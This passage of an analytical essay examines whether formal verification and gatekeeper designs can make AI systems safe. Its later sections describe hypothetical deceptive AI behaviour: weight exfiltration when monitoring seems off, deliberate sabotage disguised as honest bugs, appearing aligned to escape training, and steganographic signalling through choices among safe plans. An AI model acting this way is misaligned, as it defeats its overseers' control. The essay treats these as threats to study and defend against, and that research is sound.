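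Their defence is that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what a system should optimise, so the difficulty is not unique to proof. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases where two candidates disagree. The defence is fair, but proof carries an extra risk. Greg Anderson, a verification researcher, says it is a classic problem in the field that people place a lot of confidence in a verified system, even when the specification omits some of the ways the system can go wrong.

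### Taking the specification from an overseer

Christiano suggested three ways to do without a hand-written specification. All of them rely on an overseer (a person or an AI-assisted system) that can recognise a catastrophic output when shown one.

He first proposed to use a model of the overseer as the specification. Let O(x, y) equal 1 if the overseer would judge output y catastrophic on input x, and 0 otherwise. The property to verify is then

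O(x, f(x)) = 0 for every permitted x,

where f is the network. The overseer is a physical process, so developers would have to learn O from examples, and the proof would be only as good as what they learned. Christiano acknowledged that this moves the problem from the network to the model of the overseer. He thought it still helped, because nobody needs to run O while the system is in use. O can be much slower than f and therefore more careful, and verification would carry its reliability over to the fast network.

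Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification. That is reasonable for local robustness, where checking an output means comparing a few scores, but a careful overseer is slow to consult. Developers would have to extend a limited number of judgements to every possible input. Christiano answered that the overseer would need only somewhat more computation than the network itself, so verification should also need only somewhat more.

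Shah then restated the worry, saying that a worst-case guarantee might need far more queries than training does, perhaps orders of magnitude more, and that the ratio might grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano replied that this is not true in general. He gave the case of an easy property, one that a random network has and that some network close to any given network also has. If the task itself takes up almost all of the network's capacity, verifying such a property might add little to the computation needed for training. Shah agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstruction.

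That exchange brings the argument back to whether catastrophe really is easy to avoid, but a technical difficulty remains. If O is a network, a verifier has to push its bounds through f and then through O, as if the two were one deeper network. Bounds loosen from layer to layer, so a slow and thorough O may make the proof less likely to succeed and increase the computation it needs.

Christiano next suggested building the overseer in steps by amplification, in which a system consults copies of itself. If developers have a trusted model of one copy, they can assemble a trusted model of the whole group. They then train a faster system, verify it against that model, and use copies of the faster system for the next step. The sequence still needs a trustworthy starting point, which Christiano thought developers might find by keeping to a narrow range of questions, using weaker models, or replacing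 the person at the bottom with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. The proofs would show that each system matches the one before it, so every later system would inherit any mistake in the starting point.

Christiano's last suggestion gives up the written specification altogether. He proposed giving an imaginary attacker more freedom than a real one has, as interval bounds already do, and adapting an outside catastrophe checker to evaluate the results. But the checker would have to evaluate situations that correspond to no real input, where it is unclear what would make an output catastrophic. He expected a failed attack to have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and not to count as an ordinary certificate.

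*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends this idea to systems that might learn to appear aligned so that training does not change them. The approach depends on an overseer who can work out whether a possible input would lead the system to behave unacceptably. That requires much better ways of seeing what happens inside a network.

Christiano did not think any of the three was satisfactory alone. He expected partial solutions that would need support from other techniques, which is close to the exception Shah had allowed.

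### Harmful advice

Even with a complete account of what people want, verifying many safety properties would require a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations, which involve only a system's inputs and outputs, from input-outcome relations, which involve the effects of those outputs on the world. Without a world model, a verifier can handle only input-output relations. One of their examples of a task that needs a world model is verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

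A first attempt at the specification might be

for all inputs x, f(x) is not in Bad,

where Bad is a set of forbidden answers. This fails at once, because a dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a toddler, so the same answer can be good or bad depending on the question. The repair is simple. Let Bad be a set of pairs, each made of a question and an answer, and require that the pair (x, f(x)) is never in it. Verifiers can deal with properties of this form, and Qin and colleagues' function F(x, y) already combined input and output in the same way.

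*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a harder difficulty. The researchers asked a language model how to lose weight without a gym or a paid diet plan. It suggested eating a little less than the body uses, weighing oneself once or twice a week, measuring one's waist every two weeks, and cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day if nothing changed after two or three weeks. This is reasonable advice for most adults. The researchers then considered a fictional 17-year-old who had recently returned to a healthy weight after anorexia, for whom counting and measuring could trigger a relapse. The answer did tell people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the very end.

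The question and the answer are the same for both readers. Let w be the relevant facts about the person and her surroundings, and let harm(x, y, w) be 1 if answer y to question x does harm given those facts.

| Reader | Question | Answer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy adult (w1) | x | y | 0 |
| teenager recovering from anorexia (w2) | x | y | 1 |

If the pair (x, y) is in Bad, the specification forbids an answer that is harmless to the adult. If the pair is not in Bad, the specification permits an answer that harms the teenager. No set of pairs gives the right result for both of them, however much effort goes into writing it. The property people want is

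harm(x, f(x), w) = 0 for every x and w that can occur together,

and stating it requires an account of which people ask which questions and what happens to them afterwards. That account is a world model.

One such case is enough for the logical point, and Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how often it matters in practice. Professionals in health and finance invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and three leading models of 2025 answered general questions that any of these users might ask. Another language model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. With the profile, the average score for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe), while the score for users with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly.

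The size of that drop is uncertain. The researchers did not systematically check the scores against human experts, and their instructions allowed the judge to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, which could explain part of the drop.

The financial example is also less clear than the one about dieting. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt inherits a small sum, and the model suggests putting it in a savings account while he thinks. With card interest above 20% and savings interest at about 4%, leaving $3,500 there for a year would cost him at least $560. But the next step in the same answer was to pay off expensive debt. Whether the advice harms him depends on how soon he does that, so w has to include what the reader does with an answer as well as who the reader is.

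*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides larger and more realistic evidence. The researchers collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier conversation. A language model rated the safety of the replies with and without that information. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without it were rated high-risk with it, and between 5.6% and 9.9% of those rated high-risk without it were rated low-risk with it. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness. Depending on the country, 28% to 38% of these were rated high-risk without the information and 55% to 68% with it.

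These results give the dead-end argument less support than they seem to. Everything the judge learned about a user came from text the user had typed into ChatGPT, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the facts needed to avoid harm were usually already in the history. If x means the whole history instead of the latest question, the adult and the teenager may have different inputs, and a set of forbidden pairs can then rule out an answer for one but allow it for the other. Enlarging the input in this way turns some input-outcome properties back into input-output properties. But the verifier must then cover every history a person might have, which is a far larger set than the neighbourhood of one question.

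Allowing a larger input doesn't help when the system never receives the relevant facts. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question. They chose the details by asking either professionals what mattered most for safety or ordinary users what they would probably mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the complete profile. Some facts are also unknown to the user, such as an undiagnosed illness, and others lie in the future.

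Critics doubt that anyone could build a world model good enough to fill this gap. The essay *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* argues that chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality.

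### Rules that hold in every possible world

One reply keeps the specification on outputs and makes it stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" rules, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. At the extreme, a rule covers all possible worlds and needs no particular world model. For the chatbot, define a new set:

Bad* contains (x, y) if harm(x, y, w) = 1 for at least one possible w.

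Bad* is a set of pairs, so "(x, f(x)) is never in Bad*" is an input-output property. If it holds, no user is harmed, whatever their circumstances. The adult and the teenager don't create a contradiction, because the rule forbids giving the weight-loss answer to anyone, since it is harmful in one possible world.

A rule that withholds any answer that could harm someone would make an assistant less useful. If an answer is dangerous only to people with a condition that affects one person in a thousand, the assistant must also withhold it from the other 999. Almost any specific advice about food, medicine, exercise or money could hurt somebody, so an assistant that obeyed the rule could offer little beyond questions and referrals. Conditional answers, such as "do not follow this plan if you have ever had an eating disorder", might let it say more, but they work only if readers know their own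 circumstances and notice the warning.

Developers could also leave out very unlikely worlds, but they would need some of the world model they were trying to avoid in order to decide which worlds are unlikely for a person who asks a given question.

Conservative rules sacrifice much less usefulness where only a small and recognisable group of outputs is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list of sequences, a checker can enforce the rule without knowing anything about the human body, and ordinary customers lose almost nothing. The proposal discussed earlier, which would require all synthetic DNA to be safe for humans, would depend on biology nobody yet understands. Harmful advice is therefore close to the worst case for output rules. The acts alignment researchers fear most, such as disabling a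 monitoring system, may be easier to block, because an assistant seldom has a good reason to perform them.

### Beliefs and intentions

Another possible solution to the advice problem is to forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, rather than advice that is in fact harmful. The assistant that answered the teenager would satisfy this rule, since it knew nothing of her illness, while an assistant that knowingly misled someone would break it. The rule also avoids the need to predict what happens to each user. But as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, verifying it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings.

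No specification written only in terms of inputs and outputs can express a rule against knowingly giving bad advice. Two assistants could give the same answer to every question, including a recommendation for a certain herbal remedy. One has learned that the remedy works, while the other has learned that it doesn't but recommends it because training rewarded the recommendation. Only the second assistant breaks the rule, but an input-output specification must give both the same result because their answers are identical. Rules against lying, or against obeying instructions only while it is advantageous, have the same problem.

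Verifiers can look beyond outputs, however. The newer query language described earlier lets users set conditions on values inside a network. Suppose researchers found a quantity b(x), computed somewhere in the hidden layers, that was positive exactly when the system represented its own advice as harmful. They could then ask a verifier to prove that

b(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted x.

This has the form of an ordinary verification query, but b is missing. The obstacle is therefore understanding what the numbers inside the network represent.

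To illustrate why that understanding would help, Christiano imagined aliens who use evolution to produce human mathematicians and then give them problems to solve. If the aliens only test behaviour, they may conclude that humans always do the work faithfully. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Knowing the reasons for behaviour helps predict it in situations nobody has tested.

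Christiano also warned against using such a tool carelessly. If developers keep discarding models whose inner workings look dangerous, they may eventually select a model whose dangers they cannot detect. He advised anyone unsure of their methods to treat even one discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of removing that failure and carrying on. The same caution applies to a certificate about b, because training a network until the proof succeeds might remove the harmful belief or might move it somewhere b does not measure.

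### A difference in kind or an unwritten set

A deceptive system is dangerous because of what it eventually does, and what it does is an output. Suppose an assistant behaves well in every test, then reads a message suggesting that its monitoring is switched off and copies its own weights to an outside server. The message is part of an input, and the commands that copy the weights are an output. Let X be the set of inputs that matter, and let Malign be the set of pairs in which the system competently works against its overseers. The requirement is

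(x, f(x)) is not in Malign, for every x in X.

Local robustness has the same form, where X is the box of inputs around one photograph and the forbidden pairs are those with a changed label. A proof of the new requirement would cover the moment when monitoring seemed to be off, so nobody would need to know why the assistant had behaved well until then. The humans in Christiano's example would fail the requirement too, because it would cover the chance to escape.

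Deliberate misconduct also differs from the weight-loss case in what the input contains. In the weight-loss case, the harm to the teenager depended on a fact the assistant never received. A network's output depends only on its weights and its input, if the random numbers used to choose each word count as input. An assistant that waits for its monitoring to be switched off must therefore receive some sign that this has happened, or act on a guess. The trigger for this kind of failure is in the input, and a proof over all inputs would have to account for it.

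Subtle sabotage is harder to specify. Suppose an assistant writes a program with a security flaw that takes an expert to find. An honest assistant might write that program by mistake, and a dishonest one might write the same program on purpose in response to the same request. If Malign includes this request and program, honest mistakes violate the specification, but if it excludes them, sabotage passes. Developers could choose to forbid both, but then the assistant must never write a serious security flaw, which even very good programmers cannot promise. Christiano's hope depended on a property that networks could satisfy by a wide margin. Never planting a flaw deliberately might be such a property, but never writing one is not. Intentions matter to verification mainly because a rule about outputs can prohibit the harm only by prohibiting innocent errors too.

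Harm can also build up over many steps. An agent might rent a server, create an account and move files, with each act unobjectionable on its own. The specification would then have to cover whole sequences of inputs and outputs. Each new input depends on how the world responded to the last output, so the proof again needs a world model unless it covers every possible response.

For open misconduct, the remaining problem is to write down X and Malign. A simple choice for X is every text up to the length the system accepts, but that set includes a vast number of strings that nobody will ever send, and one bad response to any of them would make the proof fail. Limiting X to realistic inputs would help, but as Cordeiro and colleagues observed of far simpler networks, those inputs usually have no precise mathematical description.

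"Malign" is difficult in another way. Christiano thought a strong overseer could realistically recognise a malign pair when shown one, though the overseer might need to know how the system arrived at its answer. People can recognise a cat in a photograph without a definition of "cat", so robustness researchers took the correct label from a person and proved that it held for nearby images. The same approach would let an overseer approve an assistant's response to one request and then certify its responses to slight variations of that request, but it would not cover the unfamiliar situation in which a deceptive system changes its behaviour.

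The dead-end argument is therefore strongest for harms that depend on facts outside the input and for sabotage that looks like an honest mistake, because no set of input-output pairs captures either exactly. For blatant acts against overseers, the required property has the same form as those that verifiers already prove, but nobody can write down the sets of inputs and outputs that define it. Better specifications could reduce that serious obstacle, but they could not remove the difference in kind in the first two cases.

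### What undecidability rules out

Some writers make a stronger claim, that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They usually rely on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from trivial properties that all programs have or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to highly capable AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

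*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains why the conclusion doesn't follow. Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that works for every program, while developers want to know about one particular program. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs, and CSER replies that engineers could design it not to.

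A neural network with fixed weights is an even clearer case, because it accepts inputs up to a limited length and performs a fixed number of steps on each, so it always stops. If its vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments and its input contains 1,000 of them, there are 50,000^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^4699. No computer could try them all, but the number is finite, so any input-output property that a computer can check on one input is decidable in principle for that network. The difficulty is the amount of computation, which undecidability theorems do not address.

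In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) presents a more careful version of the impossibility argument and accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety for one fixed, finite system, although some specifications would make the search impossibly long. Similarly, chess is finite and every position has a correct evaluation, but nobody can calculate them all. The paper's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast for every system and every specification, but practical verifiers already give up completeness or speed.

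The more distinctive result in Gumbau Mezquita's paper is that no algorithm can decide, for all systems that rewrite themselves, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. A certificate for the old version therefore may not hold for the new one. But the theorem again rules out only a method that works for all such systems. Developers can still try to verify a particular proposed successor before installing it, and can refuse any change that lacks a proof.

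Undecidability is a more serious problem for verifying an agent that writes and runs its own code, because the network and the computer together can execute nearly any program. But the overseers can choose which programs to allow, and most useful code is far simpler than the examples in the undecidability theorems. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* gives the example of a program that crashes only if a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers is false, and argues that this is bad code that no reviewer should accept.

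## The view that guarantees must come from outside the network

Supporters of a third position on robustness verification agree that advanced AI needs formal proof, but they don't expect to get it by analysing the weights of a large network. They would install a gatekeeper, a checker between an AI system and the world that passes only outputs accompanied by a valid proof. If overseers can refuse any program that lacks a proof, they may not need to prove anything about the network that wrote it.

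Steve Omohundro, who worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on their 2024 framework, explained the choice in early 2025. He pointed to research that proves properties of simpler networks by enclosing their behaviour in intervals and polyhedra, as bound propagation does. He agreed with critics that this was unlikely to be practical for the systems now of interest, such as transformers. With a gatekeeper, the network may reach its answer in any way, provided that it also supplies a proof that the answer meets the specification. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking it is simple and takes little computation.

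Dalrymple and colleagues add that the surroundings of an AI system may be easier to describe than the system itself. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They regard whether the surroundings are easier to describe as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

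### Three components and their levels

Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system, or a single output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

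| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
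| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks supplying some concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1 to 3: increasingly systematic tests | 4 and 5: automated attacks; 6 and 7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what remains unchecked; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

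A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people don't have to understand the proof. They only have to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

By this ranking, a sound verifier that certifies an image classifier reaches level 9, since it shows that no permitted input can cause a failure. But its specification is a limited, hand-written rule, and it has no world model. Researchers who want to bound effects in the world therefore have to build a world model and a fuller specification.

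A single system can mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Robustness verifiers treat image pixels the same way, allowing any change within a stated set.

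### A gatekeeper step by step

Suppose the gatekeeper is checking an AI system that controls the flow into a town's water tank, and the specification requires the depth to stay between 2 and 10 metres. In the world model, each hour's inflow raises the water level, and demand lowers it by 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The depth sensor reads 5 metres and may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres.

1. The AI system proposes an inflow of 2 metres an hour for the next three hours.
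2. It attaches a proof. The true depth starts between 4.8 and 5.2 metres and rises by 0.5 to 1.5 metres an hour, so after three hours it lies between 6.3 and 9.7. It never leaves the safe range on the way.
3. The gatekeeper checks the arithmetic, and checks that the proof uses the agreed world model, the agreed specification and the current sensor reading.
4. If everything is in order, the gatekeeper sends the plan to the pumps. If the system had proposed four hours of the same inflow, the depth could have reached 11.2 metres and no valid proof would exist. The gatekeeper would then reject the plan and leave the tank to a simple backup controller.
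5. While the plan runs, a monitor compares events with the world model. If demand falls to 0.3 metres an hour, the model is wrong, and the backup controller takes over.

The proof in the second step is interval bound propagation, applied to a model of a tank instead of the layers of a network. The guarantee about water depth doesn't depend on the size of the network that produced the plan or on whether it is hostile, because every plan has to pass the same check. However, the specification covers only depth, so the gatekeeper would also pass a plan that wasted electricity.

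Nora Ammann, another of the framework's co-authors, describes a version with a weaker requirement. The gatekeeper only has to show that, after the next step or two, the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. This makes each proof shorter, but the backup controller must be trustworthy.

Short horizons also limit the effect of errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

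(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes one step an hour, that gives 97.6% for a day but only 36.8% for 1,000 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

A safe plan could still carry a hidden message. If 51 inflow settings would pass the check, the choice among them can convey about 5.7 bits of information an hour, or 136 bits a day, to anyone who knows the code. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Few engineering problems have a single correct solution, though, so the specification would have to define which safe plan is best as well as which plans are safe. Ammann also suggests a looser limit on how much information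 the choice can convey.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users and gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem. In the tank example, the proof depends on the claim that demand never exceeds 1.5 metres an hour, which a burst pipe would make false. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers directly and asking why each would or would not occur.

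Andrew Dickson made a similar criticism in August 2024, citing the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson also pointed out that self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing, despite heavy investment and an obvious commercial reason to offer one.

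Ammann replied to both critics in early 2025. She argued that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that says a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it doesn't predict the temperature. The technical name for such a model is a sound over-approximation. Let W be the set of things that could really happen after an output, and M the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

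W ⊆ M,

which means that M contains everything in W. If every outcome in M is safe, every outcome that can really happen is safe too. Engineers therefore do not need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson had considered out of reach.

The engineers could widen the range of demand in the tank model to between 0 and 3 metres an hour, to allow for burst pipes and for hours when nobody uses water. The three-hour plan would then break both the lower and upper depth limits, because the depth could fall to 1.8 metres or rise to 11.2. The wider model is more likely to be sound, but it makes the gatekeeper reject plans that would almost always have been fine, which is a drawback of over-approximation that robustness researchers know well.

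Ammann's reply meets the demand for exactness but leaves part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection unanswered. The claim that W lies inside M is about the world, so it needs evidence from measurement and experience and can't be proved within the model. Ammann accepts this and relies on monitoring to catch the errors. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if its proponents really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because engineers often prove that a system is safe under certain assumptions and then monitor whether those assumptions hold. It is harder to answer his complaint that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI systems when they argue that it is important.

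Ammann largely concedes the limits. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar problems that science already understands well. She says its purpose is to contain an advanced AI system and still get useful work from it, without changing the system's goals. A gatekeeper therefore offers less than an alignment guarantee. It limits what a system can do through one channel, and protects people only if the system has no other way to act.

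The dispute over synthetic DNA shows that the difficulty of building a model depends on what it has to predict. Dickson assumed that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposed predicting only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Researchers would test each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, modelling only a tiny patch of membrane. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be far easier than simulating a body. It would not cover every kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools, and those don't need to enter the cell as a virus does.

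Omohundro answered more simply that he and the physicist Max Tegmark had never proposed having a machine work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would make sure the synthesiser produced only those. Like the list of forbidden pathogens discussed earlier, this keeps biology out of the proof, but the guarantee then depends on the board's judgement.

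Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can check the proof's logic, but can't easily tell whether it describes the machine they received. The user of an online chatbot knows even less about what is running. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Such methods don't yet exist in a form that would cover a whole AI service.

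Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would accept the restriction. Omohundro argues that an AI system that only takes formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people need solved. Hatfield-Dodds replies that such tools would perform worse than ordinary machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. Anyone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. If he is right, gatekeepers will prevent catastrophe only where laws or agreements require them.

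### ARIA's programme from 2023 to 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice, and its history shows what its directors took from robustness verification. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) made the case for funding. The area looked neglected because fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar formal methods, and it looked promising because of the progress on large neural networks mentioned earlier. As evidence of that progress, Dalrymple cited a paper on branch-and-bound and the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

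The programme cited robustness verification as a reason for optimism, but it did not plan to verify the weights of advanced AI. Dalrymple wrote that formally verifying fully general AI might be impossible. He proposed using such AI to develop specifications for ambitious tasks, and then solutions that a verifier could certify. The results on neural networks showed that formal methods were improving, but not that they could handle the intended task.

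The programme began in mid-2024. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part, but its *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists that part as cancelled. Dalrymple explains why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He had already concluded that the selection process would probably end with no winning team. As a first demonstration of the programme's tools, he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

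In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann reports a larger change. The original plan was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By 2026, she considered timely international agreement less likely. The programme therefore moved the £18 million to mathematical tools and turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A verified firewall protects a power grid from any attacker, including an AI system that no gatekeeper controls. Unlike the protection first planned, it does not constrain the AI system itself.

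Starting with software had a precedent. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The labour of writing the proofs had kept the method from spreading, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that labour.

The 2026 thesis still includes methods from robustness verification. Ammann lists abstract interpretation (the general theory behind bound propagation), branch-and-bound, and certificates from the SMT solvers described earlier among the kinds of certificate that the new tools should support. She also wants the tools to handle systems that contain neural networks, such as a power grid with a neural controller. If an AI system's output is a small network that will make decisions by itself, a gatekeeper has to verify that network.

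One suitable kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step and so shows that a system settles down. Suppose x measures how far a grid has drifted from its target, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without control, the drift grows by a fifth at each step. A controller adds a correction

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x),

which equals −0.5x, so the next drift is 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x. Take the size of the drift as the Lyapunov function:

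V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The grid returns to its target if V(0.7x) is less than V(x) for every x in the range except zero. Robustness verifiers can check this kind of condition because the controller and V are both small ReLU networks and the condition covers a whole region of inputs. The familiar problem of loose bounds also arises here. For x between 0.1 and 1, plain intervals allow V to rise by as much as 1.05, but tracking the formulas shows that V changes by −0.3x, a fall of at least 0.03.

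For realistic systems, Ammann expects AI to train a neural network as the Lyapunov function, because writing one by hand would be hopeless. A small, trusted checker would then test it. Listing these methods in a funding document is only modest evidence that anyone will use them, but there is a mathematical reason to list them. Gatekeepers remove the need to verify the large network that proposes a solution, but they can still require proofs about smaller networks within the solution or the world model.

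### What cheaper proofs change

Dalrymple and colleagues admitted in 2024 that even simple guarantees about software required a great deal of highly specialised work, and they expected AI to take over much of it. In May 2026, Yao still wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was too expensive for most production use.

The effort required then fell quickly. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024 and expected it to take years.

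In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied formal verification to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Either way, no team of people could have written them by hand in a reasonable time.

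The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 places where the tests feed data into a library, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

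These are input-output properties, like those in robustness verification, but each proof covers every possible file up to the size limit instead of the neighbourhood of one input. Programmers had written the code in steps that a proof can follow, which nobody has done for the weights of a neural network. The model of the computer is a modest world model. RISC-V is simpler to model than the x86 processors in most servers and personal computers, but the extension to x86 has begun. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program under Linux.

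All of these projects began with a specification that was easy to obtain. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, and the existing tests already identified which code to examine. But a program can meet the no-crash specification and still give wrong answers, as an image library would if it returned a blank picture for every file.

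Some other tasks come with a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating programs from C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The translation should do what the original did, so the original largely serves as the specification. A proof that the two match is therefore worthwhile even if nobody has written down what the program is for, although any mistake in the original's logic will carry over.

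For most other software, the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise part of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells help with those tasks, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, also warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

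AI can write specifications too, at least for small programs. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, reports an evaluation of Anthropic's coding agent on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in the proof language Lean. The agent wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems. A stricter automatic test, which checks for equivalence with a reference answer, accepted 81.3% on the error-free part of the benchmark. The difference may come partly from the strictness of the test, but it also suggests that a sensible reading of a short request can differ from what its author meant. Unlike these problems, a rule against harmful advice has no agreed answer to compare a specification with.

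Faster proofs also make it easier to improve a specification. Engineers had to choose a property carefully and keep it when a proof took years, but if a proof takes days, they can try a specification, see which unwanted programs satisfy it, and revise it. Ammann wants to support this cycle with tools that show people surprising cases and hidden assumptions, because she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specification as AI takes over the proofs. In her reply to critics, she warned against letting AI write the world models unsupervised, since a mistaken or scheming system could build its errors into the standard used to judge it. People would still have to read and approve the models, and faster proofs don't by themselves make that work faster.

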